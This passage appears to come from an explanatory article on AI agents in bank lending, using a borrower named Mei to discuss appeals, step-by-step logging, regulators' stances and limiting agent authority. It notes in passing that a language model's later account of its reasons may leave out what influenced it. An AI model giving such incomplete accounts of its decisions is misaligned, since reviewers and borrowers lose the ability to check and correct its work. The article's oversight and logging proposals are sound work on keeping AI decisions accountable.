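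In another version, the agent makes no mistake. The bank's rule excludes contracts that can end with less than 90 days' notice, and Mei's requires only 30. She accepts this but asks why the whole 6,000 counts as zero. The reviewer doesn't know, and asks the people responsible for the rule instead of inventing a reason. Thornhill proposes that the bank record separately whether it has answered the objection, whether the original reason still stands, and what the final decision is. Here the refusal stands and the objection remains open. Recording this is more honest than telling Mei that a human has confirmed the result, but she still doesn't get the loan, and no bank has tested the proposal.

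For each step, the bank should save the input, the output, the source of the data and the rule or model version used, so that it can correct one step and rerun the later ones. It should save these details as the agent works, because a language model's later account of its reasons may omit what influenced it. If another agent prepares the review file, the reviewer also needs the original documents, because the file could repeat a mistake the first agent made, such as misreading a payment.

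Regulators are still working out their approach. An HKMA official said that AI now sometimes makes decisions itself, and that the authority would never accept a bank blaming a machine for a failure in its controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026 and revised it in May. The Asian Banker's *How much authority should banks give AI agents* describes a shift in focus from checking what AI produces to deciding what it may do. In the United States, April 2026 guidance on bank models excludes agents because they are changing so fast, according to the blog post *Agent Risk Management*.

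Limiting an agent's authority can make appeals easier to judge. If an agent may sort payments and draft a refusal but can't send it, an employee has a chance to notice that 6,000 dollars a month is missing from Mei's income. The employee would need both the bank statements and the draft, and time to compare them.
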